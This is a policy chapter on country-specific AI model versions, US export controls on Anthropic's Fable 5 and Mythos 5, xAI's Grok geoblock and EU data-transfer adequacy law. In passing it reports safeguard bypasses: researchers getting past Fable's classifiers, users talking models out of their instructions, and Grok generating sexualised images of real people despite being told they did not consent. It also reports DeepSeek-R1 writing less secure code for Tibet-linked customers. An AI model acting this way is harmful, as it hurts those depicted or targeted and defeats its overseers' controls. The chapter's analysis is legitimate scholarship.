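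## Giving each country its own version of the model

If governments agree on common safety tests but keep their own rules on content, developers have to make the same model behave differently in different countries. A *regional version* is a model or service that a developer has configured for one country or region.

Some governments want their own version of a model whether or not laws conflict. OpenAI offers partner countries a customised ChatGPT. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a trial with students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), OpenAI is also working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version that fits the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates.

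### Where a developer can make the change

| Layer | What differs by country | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and weights | The model itself | A second training run and a second full set of tests | Too expensive for most countries |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on top of a shared model | Moderate, plus new tests for each version | Can weaken earlier safety training |
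| System instructions | Text the model receives before the user's message | Almost nothing | The model may not follow it |
| Output filters | A separate program that checks requests and answers | Building and running the filter | Blocks harmless requests and misses some harmful ones |
| Account terms | Who may sign up, and for which functions | Little, unless the developer checks identities | People can lie |
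| Withdrawal | Whether the service is on sale at all | Lost revenue | Residents lose the model |

Only the first layer reliably keeps something out of a model. If a country banned training on certain data, a developer could train a separate model without that data, but a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning is much cheaper because it adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. It changes how the model tends to answer and leaves most of what it has learned in place. But Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its safety training, so a developer with 20 national versions needs to test all 20 after each update.

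A developer can change system instructions within minutes, for example to tell the model that the user is in Germany and that German law bans certain symbols. But a persistent user can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Filters are harder to bypass this way because they run outside the model.

A developer could use different filters to give countries different versions of the same model. Anthropic has done something similar for different groups of users. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "share the same underlying model", according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Filters also block legitimate work, however. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests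 that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

### Working out where a user is

A service usually infers a user's country from the IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. Regional registries assign blocks of these numbers to network operators, and commercial databases match each block to a place. The databases usually get the country right, but they fail when a user connects through a virtual private network (VPN), because the service sees the address of the VPN's server, which is elsewhere. A phone roaming abroad may also appear to be in its home country. The service can compare the address with other clues, such as the country of the payment card, the phone number or the device's location.

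Courts have long accepted imperfect methods of locating users. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, even though the court's experts estimated that Yahoo could recognise only about 70% of them by IP address, and nearly 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. Today's methods are better, but even a small error rate affects many requests. If users in a country send a chatbot 10 million requests a day and the developer locates 99% of them correctly, 100,000 still escape the national filter. That can be acceptable under a law that requires reasonable efforts, but not under one that forbids even a single prohibited answer.

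Travel creates a different problem because some laws depend on where a person lives and others on where she is. If the user from Munich takes her phone to Turkey, a filter based on her current location gives her the Turkish version, although she may keep her German consumer rights there. A filter based on her account's country gives her the German version, which may break a Turkish rule about what people can see in Turkey.

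The developer knows even less about where a user is when the user reaches the model through another company. A firm in Dublin may send all its customers' requests to the model from one server, wherever those customers live.

None of these clues reveals nationality. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* says restricting access by location is technically simpler than restricting it by citizenship, because a service with hundreds of millions of users cannot separate them by citizenship without knowing who each of them is. In June 2026 the US government asked a company to impose roughly this kind of citizenship restriction.

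### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

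Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In later tests, Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration in the researchers' report of how to exploit a flaw.

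Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. Blocking foreign IP addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Checking passports would have wrongly excluded permanent residents. The export rules treat them like citizens, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so a French engineer could use Fable with a green card but not on a temporary visa. Anthropic had no reliable way to check citizenship or permanent residence in real time. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was meant to prepare for such checks.

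The government's legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it needs a licence, and cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying that rule to all foreigners. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

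The government's best argument is *distillation*, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with some effort, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An order that covered only the weights would have been easier to defend legally, but it would hardly have affected customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein points out that it would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

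No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 again to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter granting this permission, which also covered the foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable stayed in place. Anthropic could apply this version of the rule because it sorted organisations by name instead of people by nationality.

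Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. His announcement, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, cited a new evaluation of the risks and named no conditions. Anthropic published its own side of the settlement:

- a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8;
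- early government access to the most capable new models and their safeguards, for testing before broad release;
- quick reports to the government on serious ways around the safeguards;
- staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These are promises, but the government has a way to press for more. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the government's voluntary review of new models (S&P Global, 2026).

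The new classifier applies to Americans as well as foreigners, and it blocks more of everyone's routine coding requests. So a rule about foreigners first removed the model for everyone and then led to a single, stricter version. This is strong evidence against nationality rules for mass services, but weaker evidence against rules based on location, which a developer can apply roughly even at short notice.

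### xAI's partial block on Grok images

In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain and the EU opened investigations. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to users worldwide. It also promised a rule based on location, saying it would "geoblock" the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", in a statement quoted by DW.

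The measures did not cover every route into the same model. PBS News' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, an Associated Press report, found the next morning that free users could still edit images through a button on X and Grok's own website and app. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear that morning. Although the first-day faults may only reflect haste at xAI, The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok went on producing such pictures when nine Reuters reporters tested it after the restrictions, even after they warned it that the people shown did not consent.

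Even a perfect geoblock would have left a bigger gap. The Media Leader noted that a paying user in a country where the images were legal could still make one of a person living in a country where they were illegal. The block stops British users from making illegal images, but the law mainly aims to protect the people pictured, who may live in a different country from the user. Regional versions therefore work much better for laws that limit what residents may see than for laws that protect residents from what others do to them.

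### When a court can order a worldwide change

A government that finds a national block too weak may demand a change worldwide. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such demands twice in autumn 2019.

When the EU's "right to be forgotten" required Google to remove certain links from searches for people's names, Google removed them only on its European sites. It also offered to hide the links from anyone searching from the country of the person concerned, but the French privacy regulator fined it €100,000. In *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links on its sites for all member states and, where necessary, take measures that prevented or "seriously discouraged" users in the EU from reaching them through other versions. The Court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either, so a national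 authority may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020 because French law had not given the regulator the power to order worldwide removal.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18), a Facebook user had called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf". After an Austrian court issued an injunction, Facebook blocked the post in Austria. The Court of Justice held that EU law allows a national court to order removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order can also cover posts with essentially the same content, as long as Facebook does not have to assess each one independently.

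Under both rulings, EU law allows but does not require worldwide orders, and national law decides whether a court can make one. Suppose a chatbot tells users everywhere that a politician in Vienna took bribes. An Austrian court could probably order the developer to stop this worldwide. The developer would have to take the order seriously if it had an Irish subsidiary or other assets in Europe. American courts would be unlikely to enforce the order, because a 2010 federal law bars them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

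A developer can easily apply such an order too broadly. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after the chatbot falsely said he had been in prison. The block applied in every country and affected everyone else named Brian Hood.

### Weights that leave the developer's control

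When a developer publishes a model's weights, users get only what was trained into the weights, without the developer's filters, system instructions or location checks. Anyone can then run the model in any country. A licence can exclude some countries, as Meta's does for Llama 3.2, but it depends on users obeying it.

Chinese content rules reach users abroad through a model's training. DeepSeek's own chatbot has a filter that deletes some answers about Chinese politics as they appear. A downloaded copy lacks the filter but keeps the behavior the model learned in training. In 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, measured one effect of this behavior by giving a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 ordinary programming tasks with added details about the customer. About 19% of the code had serious security flaws when the request contained nothing politically sensitive, and 27% did when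 the customer was an industrial site in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, the model refused about 45% of the time. CrowdStrike suspected that the effect was an accidental result of political training and had no evidence that DeepSeek intended it.

Others can retrain the weights, but the old behaviour may survive. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 with about 40,000 prompts on subjects that China censors. Can Rager and colleagues then tested a smaller model from the same project. The full version answered freely, but some refusals in line with Chinese government positions returned in a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Companies often run compressed copies because they are cheaper, so testing only the full model can miss restrictions that customers will encounter.

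The same thing happens to safety measures. If Europe required a filter against help with cyberattacks, the filter would be missing from every downloaded copy, including those in Europe. A government can still regulate companies that host such a model for customers, but it can't do much about someone who runs the model at home.

### Which country's law an agent should follow

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, such as making purchases or writing and running software. It may act in several countries within a minute, so the user's location no longer determines which rules apply.

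*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents to refuse illegal acts, even ones their users order. It gives priority to high-stakes settings such as government, and to core laws such as criminal and constitutional law. The paper is largely about the United States, and the ten open questions at the end do not include which country's law an agent should obey.

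The gap affects their other answers. They find it appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule and act accordingly, so that it does not act on eccentric legal theories of its own. But an agent working across borders first has to choose which court's ruling to predict. Suppose a user in New York tells an agent to phone a shop in Berlin and secretly record the call. New York law allows this if one party consents, but secret recording is a crime in Germany. The agent would record the call if it followed its prediction about a New York court, and refuse if it followed its prediction about a German one.

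*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists places whose law might apply to an agent, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. It also raises the question of whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these. Users seem the worst choice, since they would tend to pick whichever law allowed what they wanted. The paper suggests giving agents location data, up-to-date collections of each country's law, and rules about jurisdiction in their system instructions. The location data would have all the faults described above. Testing would also be difficult, because tests of legal reasoning usually cover only one country's law, as *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. An agent that scores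 well on questions about American law may still do badly on questions about Korean law.

An agent could refuse to do anything that any relevant country forbids. In the example, it would ask the shop for permission to record, which would satisfy both laws with little inconvenience. For speech, the same policy would let the most restrictive country involved decide what the agent could say. The policy also fails when obeying one country's law means breaking another's. An agent managing Bank Melli's contracts for Telekom Deutschland, for example, could only have stopped and asked a person.

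The preference for core laws makes the problem smaller, because theft, fraud and extortion are crimes almost everywhere. An agent that refuses to commit them rarely has to choose which country's law to follow. The hard cases are mostly about speech, privacy and trade restrictions. In those cases, an agent could follow the law of the place where its user works by default, and ask a person before doing something that seems to be illegal where it takes effect. Someone would still have to decide how doubtful the agent should be before it asks, since an agent that stopped at every possible conflict would be of little use for international work.

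### What separate versions gain and what they cost

Regional versions of a model let a developer comply with conflicting national content laws without imposing one country's rules on the others. They are the most direct way to do this when a law concerns only what residents see.

Large markets get most of the benefit. If a national version costs $2 million a year to build and test, and a small country brings in $500,000 of profit, the developer will leave or hope that nobody enforces the law. Governments and companies also worry about depending on foreign versions, more so since June. Lawfare describes a loss of trust in American models and quotes the Japanese developer Sakana advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". More suppliers would make customers less vulnerable to a single government's order, but regulators would have more models to test.

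Censorship also becomes easier. A company that has built a filter for one country can no longer tell the next government that filtering is impossible, and each further list of banned subjects takes little work to add. OpenAI has published rules meant to limit this. Local versions of ChatGPT may change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in that answer what kind of information is missing and why.

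The notice is useful because people who know something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But the two rules can conflict, since leaving out facts can change the balance of an answer as much as adding false ones. OpenAI makes these promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so they do not clearly cover an app that another company builds on its models. A government could also ban the notice, and OpenAI would then have to break its own rule, break the law or leave the country.

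Uneven safety is the most serious drawback, because some harms cross borders even when the filters work perfectly. If a developer blocks help with cyberattacks only where the law requires it, an attacker in a country without such a law can use the unfiltered version against a hospital in a country that has one. OpenAI applies its bans on help with weapons of mass destruction and terrorism to every deployment, whatever the country. Other developers should do the same, and let versions differ only where a mistake would mostly affect that version's users.

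## Adequacy decisions in data-transfer law

Developers can build regional versions to comply with different national laws, but governments can also reduce the conflict themselves through *adequacy decisions*. In an adequacy decision, one state finds that another's legal system protects an interest well enough, and lifts a restriction for that country. The finding is unilateral, so the other state does not have to sign anything or reciprocate. The EU has made such decisions about personal data since 2000, and its Court of Justice (CJEU) has struck down two of them.

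### How a country gets on the list

The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Without this restriction, a company could escape the law by processing Europeans' data in a country with weaker rules. Article 44 allows a transfer only if it meets the conditions in the same chapter of the law, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (the CNPD) reproduces in *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*. The conditions also cover *onward transfers*, in which the recipient passes the data to another country.

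Suppose the San Francisco company serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, which sends users' chats to the parent company's servers in Oregon. The subsidiary needs a legal basis for using the chats, even if they never leave Ireland, and a separate ground for sending them to the United States.

An adequacy decision is the simplest legal ground for transferring personal data out of the EU. Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the European Commission examines the destination country's law and how officials apply it, including their access to data for national security and the remedies available to people whose data is transferred. It also considers whether an independent regulator enforces data protection and what international commitments the country has made. The decision can cover a whole country, a territory or a single sector. Canada's, for example, covers only organisations subject to its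 private-sector privacy law.

*Adequacy decisions*, a chapter in an open textbook, lists the steps for adopting one. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it. The EDPB brings together the national data protection regulators, but its opinion does not bind the Commission. After adoption, companies can send data to the country covered by the decision without asking permission.

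The Commission must monitor each country continuously and review its decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary and start talks with the country. Repeal does not make earlier transfers unlawful. Reviews can be slow. The GDPR required the Commission to report by May 2020 on the 11 decisions it had made under the previous law, but the Commission did not publish the report until January 2024, when it kept all 11 decisions in place.

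### Sending data to other countries

A company can also send data to a country that has no adequacy decision if it provides "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46. The usual safeguard is *standard contractual clauses*, which are contract terms drafted by the Commission that commit the recipient to protecting the data. A multinational group can instead write *binding corporate rules* for all its companies and have a European regulator approve them. These rules must give people enforceable rights, and a group member in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members elsewhere. The group must also tell the regulator about foreign laws that are likely to undermine the rules.

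A contract cannot bind a foreign government, which is not a party to it. The CJEU (2020) therefore held in *Schrems II* that the sender must consider the other country's surveillance law as well as the contract's clauses. If that law prevents the recipient from keeping its promises, and nothing else protects the data, the sender must stop the transfer. If the sender does not, the national regulator must suspend or ban it.

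Companies can sometimes solve this problem with encryption, by storing data abroad and keeping the key in Europe. That does not work for a chatbot hosted in Oregon, because the server has to decrypt the user's message for the model to answer it. The EDPB's 2021 recommendations on extra safeguards found no effective technical measure for cloud services that need unencrypted data, if authorities in the destination country have excessive powers to demand it. The developer could run the model on European servers, but it would still be transferring data if staff logged in from abroad to look at the chats.

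Article 49 adds narrow exceptions, for instance when a person has explicitly consented after hearing about the risks, or when a transfer is necessary to pursue a legal claim or to perform a contract with that person, such as a hotel booking in Bangkok. The last exception, for a company's "compelling legitimate interests", covers only transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people, so a chatbot with millions of users could not rely on it.

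### Orders from foreign authorities

Article 48 of the GDPR covers orders from foreign courts or agencies that require a company in the EU to hand over personal data. European courts and authorities may recognise or enforce such an order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply the article to any official request, whatever the foreign body calls it. Their examples include requests from banking regulators and authorities that approve medicines, so a request from an AI safety regulator would presumably count as well.

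Suppose California's Attorney General is investigating a cyberattack and orders Mistral, in Paris, to hand over the chats of a user in Lyon. If a treaty covers the investigation but only provides for cooperation between governments, Mistral should generally refer the Attorney General to the French authorities. If no treaty applies, Mistral has to pass a two-step test. First, it needs a legal basis for disclosing the chats, and the European Data Protection Board says that a foreign request is not enough. Mistral's legitimate interests may be enough in exceptional cases. Second, it needs a ground for the transfer. The current adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined a scheme there, and the Attorney General cannot join it, so Mistral would have to find a ground among the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR.

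Article 48 is therefore weaker than a blocking statute. It denies the foreign order any legal force in Europe but does not forbid the company to disclose the data on another ground. It does not apply when a foreign authority orders a parent company in its own country to hand over data and the parent asks its European subsidiary for that data. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer, but an adequacy decision may provide the ground.

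Most of what AI safety laws require developers to disclose, such as test results and safety frameworks, contains no personal data, so neither Article 48 nor the rest of the chapter restricts it. Incident reports that quote users' conversations are the main exception.

### What "essentially equivalent" means

The present test comes from the CJEU's *Schrems* (2015) judgment, usually called *Schrems I*. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish privacy regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States. The regulator declined to investigate, mainly because the Commission had found American protection adequate in 2000. An Irish court then asked the CJEU whether that finding bound the regulator.

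The judges held that the regulator had to examine the complaint, though only the CJEU could declare the Commission's decision invalid. They also held that, to be adequate, another country's protection of fundamental rights must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and must work in practice, but it need not be identical and may use different means. The standard is EU law read together with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not the law of any member state.

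In the American cases, this meant two requirements. The law must set clear and precise limits on government access to data and allow only the access that is strictly necessary, and people must be able to go to an independent tribunal that can give them a remedy.

American officials have long complained of a double standard. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the CJEU examines American intelligence work more closely than it can examine most French or German intelligence work. The complaint has some merit. But a European under surveillance by France can sue there and then go to the European Court of Human Rights, and the American schemes failed partly because they offered Europeans nothing similar.

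### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

The European Commission has declared US data protection adequate three times, each time only for companies that publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles.

| Scheme | Adopted | Companies taking part | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 | 3,246 (September 2013) | Struck down in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | About 5,300 (2020) | Struck down in July 2020 |
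| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | More than 3,700 (November 2026) | Upheld by the General Court in September 2025; appeal pending |

The CJEU invalidated Safe Harbour because its principles bound companies but not the American government. Companies had to disregard the principles where they conflicted with American law or national security. The court noted that the Commission's decision contained no finding that American law limited the resulting interference with Europeans' privacy, and that Europeans could not go to court to see, correct or delete the data held on them. It added that blanket access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. European regulators gave companies until the end of January 2016 to find another legal basis for their transfers.

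For Privacy Shield, the US government added written assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Schrems had meanwhile renewed his complaint, this time against Facebook's use of standard clauses, and in *Schrems II* the CJEU examined both the clauses and Privacy Shield. It upheld the clauses but found that the main American surveillance statute, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, set no limits on programmes aimed at foreigners abroad. A presidential directive restrained the agencies, but Europeans could not enforce it in court. The World Law Group's *The CJEU confirms the validity of the Standard Contractual Clauses* explains that the ombudsperson was no substitute for a court because the post lacked independence and could not bind the intelligence services.

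The CJEU allowed no transition period when it struck down Privacy Shield, and the replacement took three years. Most companies switched to standard contractual clauses, although the American laws behind the ruling applied to those transfers too. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for relying on the clauses since 2020 and ordered it to stop the transfers. Two months later the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers.

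### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

The new scheme rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes, and it created a two-stage complaints procedure. A European complains through her national regulator to a civil liberties officer in the American intelligence community, and can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court. The court is part of the executive branch, but the three judges who hear each case come from outside the government. They can issue orders that bind the intelligence agencies, but they do not tell the complainant whether anyone spied on her.

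Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or independent authority. The General Court rejected both arguments on 3 September 2025. According to the CJEU's press release *Protection des données* (2025), it found that only the Attorney General can dismiss the review court's judges, and only for cause, and that neither the Attorney General nor the agencies may interfere with their work. It also read *Schrems II* as requiring at least a judicial check after bulk collection, which the review court provides.

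*The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) criticises the judgment as softer than the two *Schrems* rulings. Part of the criticism is that the court wrote "substantially" instead of "essentially" equivalent, but this difference comes from translation, because the French text of *Schrems I* already used "substantiellement". The more important objection is that the court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, even though President Trump had removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025 and left it unable to function. The board is an American watchdog that helps to choose the review court's judges.

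Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. His four grounds, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), challenge the judges' independence, the creation of their court by executive action instead of by law, bulk collection without prior approval, and the president's power to secretly add purposes for that collection. The CJEU may never rule on these grounds. Theodore Christakis, a law professor quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects it to find the case inadmissible because the decision affects Latombe in the same way as millions of other users.

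Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported from a conference of privacy professionals that the appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026. The US Supreme Court had created a new problem for the framework on 29 June, when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and noyb, a privacy group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the independent FTC in the European Commission's decision. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* calls for an orderly withdrawal of the decision. In July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review it.

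Officials on both sides told the conference that the ruling did not threaten the framework. The American official responsible said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and his European counterpart said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Neither answer addresses Article 45, which requires the Commission to consider whether an independent regulator exists and functions effectively, and does not exempt commercial matters. The ruling also raises doubts about the review court, whose independence depends on an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, both of which a president could order changed.

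Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August 2026. If it reaches the CJEU through a national court, as his earlier cases did, Latombe's problem with standing will not arise. The judges could also consider events since 2023, because *Schrems I* requires them to take later events into account in such cases. The new challenge is therefore a greater danger to the framework than the pending appeal.

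### Other ways to control data leaving a country

China mostly regulates the exporter and the amount of data. Under its Personal Information Protection Law and rules from March 2024, a company that has exported ordinary personal data on more than a million people since 1 January of the current year must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. For between 100,000 and a million people, it can instead sign an official standard contract with the recipient and file it with the provincial authorities, or be certified by an approved body. Below 100,000, it usually needs none of these. Sensitive data, such as medical or financial records, has much lower thresholds, and exporting any amount of data that officials class as "important" requires the assessment.

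Chinese officials consider the recipient country's law in a security assessment, but each decision covers one company's transfer, and an approval lasts three years. Officials can therefore stop a single exporter without insulting a foreign government, and no court ruling can end thousands of companies' transfers on the same day. The drawback is that every large exporter has to apply separately. China's ban on giving data to foreign courts and police without approval also applies.

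The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules also focus on companies. They grew out of a scheme that Asia-Pacific governments set up in 2011, and they opened for certification in June 2025. The nine members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. A private body approved by the members checks a company's privacy policies and practices against common requirements, and the regulator in the company's own country can punish it for breaking its promises. Certification does not override national law. Japan and Singapore accept it as a ground for transfers, but the EU does not.

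The EU showed its doubts in its decision on Japan, which required Japan to stop companies there from relying on the earlier version of these certificates when they pass Europeans' data to a third country. Even when a certificate shows that a company keeps its promises, it doesn't show what the company's government will demand, which was the problem in both *Schrems* cases.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data, in force since April 2025, reverses the European default. Americans may send data anywhere except to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and to companies and people linked to them. The rule bans selling them sensitive data above certain volumes, such as genetic data on more than 100 Americans or health data on more than 10,000. It allows some other dealings under security conditions. An American developer would have to meet these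 conditions before hiring an engineer in Beijing who could read the medical chats of 20,000 users.

The purpose of the American rule is to keep foreign governments from using the data for espionage or blackmail, so it applies even if people have consented and the company has removed their names. A blacklist is much quicker to draw up than a list of adequate countries, because officials don't have to study every legal system. But it doesn't protect Americans when their data goes to an unlisted country with no privacy law.

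### DeepSeek in Italy and Berlin

European regulators have used data protection law against a foreign AI service. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. According to its privacy policy, it stored users' data in China, which has no adequacy decision. On 28 January the Italian privacy authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

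That order was only partly about transfers. The authority also objected to missing information for users, the lack of a representative in the EU and DeepSeek's refusal to cooperate. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people could still reach the chatbot through its website.

The Berlin data protection commissioner relied directly on transfer law. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data to China, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she announced that DeepSeek had broken Article 46 because it had not shown that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to that in the EU. A fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no European office, so she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act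 required the two companies to review the report promptly but left the decision on removal to them.

According to the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on what counts as a transfer, a person who gives her own data directly to a foreign company does not make one, because the rules apply only when one organisation sends data to another. DeepSeek could have argued that this covers a user in Berlin who types a question into its app, but it apparently never did. The commissioner's case depended on the next step, in which DeepSeek passed the data to other companies in China that process it on its behalf. That reading seems sound, but no European court appears to have tested it on a chatbot.

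DeepSeek did more to satisfy the regulator in South Korea. It suspended downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's suggestion. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including their prompts, to companies abroad without consent. The company had stopped sending the prompts by then, and its app returned to Korean stores the same month.

All three regulators acted against DeepSeek's own service, not its models. A company in Berlin that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own computers sends no data to China, so transfer law gives no reason to stop it. Transfer law can restrict AI only when personal data crosses a border, and it doesn't address whether the model is safe.

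### Who gets a decision

The CNPD lists 15 countries and territories with EU adequacy decisions, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Andorra and the Faroe Islands. Brazil received one in January 2026, which brings the total to at least 16 after 25 years. Well over 100 countries have data protection laws. Talks took about two years with Japan and nearly five with South Korea. The CJEU has struck down two of the three general decisions on the United States. It has not struck down a decision on any other country, though hardly anyone has challenged those decisions.

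The prospect of an adequacy decision has led some countries to change their laws. Japan adopted extra rules for data from Europe, and South Korea met an EU requirement by making its privacy regulator independent before it received its decision. Companies in countries with an adequacy decision benefit greatly because they can receive European data without special contracts or assessments.

Critics say the Commission chooses countries for their trade and political importance, and the Commission partly agrees. In a 2017 policy paper, it said that when choosing partners for talks it would consider a country's commercial ties with the EU, including any trade agreement, and the wider political relationship. It announced that it had concluded talks with Japan on 17 July 2018, the day the two sides signed a trade agreement. The United States got a third decision after the first two were struck down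 in court. The announcement came in March 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, on the same day as a deal on American gas for Europe.

Choosing partners by trade is defensible, since officials have limited time and the busiest routes matter most. Letting trade influence withdrawal is harder to defend. In November 2013 the Commission concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue in its existing form, but according to *Schrems I* it chose not to revoke the decision because revocation would hurt member companies. It opened talks with the United States instead, and the scheme stayed in force for almost two more years. The Commission does not appear ever to have withdrawn an adequacy decision on its own initiative, and the two American schemes that ended did so because one Facebook user filed complaints.

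## Applying adequacy to AI safety laws

No government has yet made an adequacy decision about another country's AI safety law. In such a decision, a government would find that the foreign law protects people about as well as its own, and would excuse developers who obey the foreign law from some domestic duties. Three American states already have a small version of this arrangement for federal law, and American and European financial regulators have used a larger one for more than ten years.

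### How American states would accept federal rules

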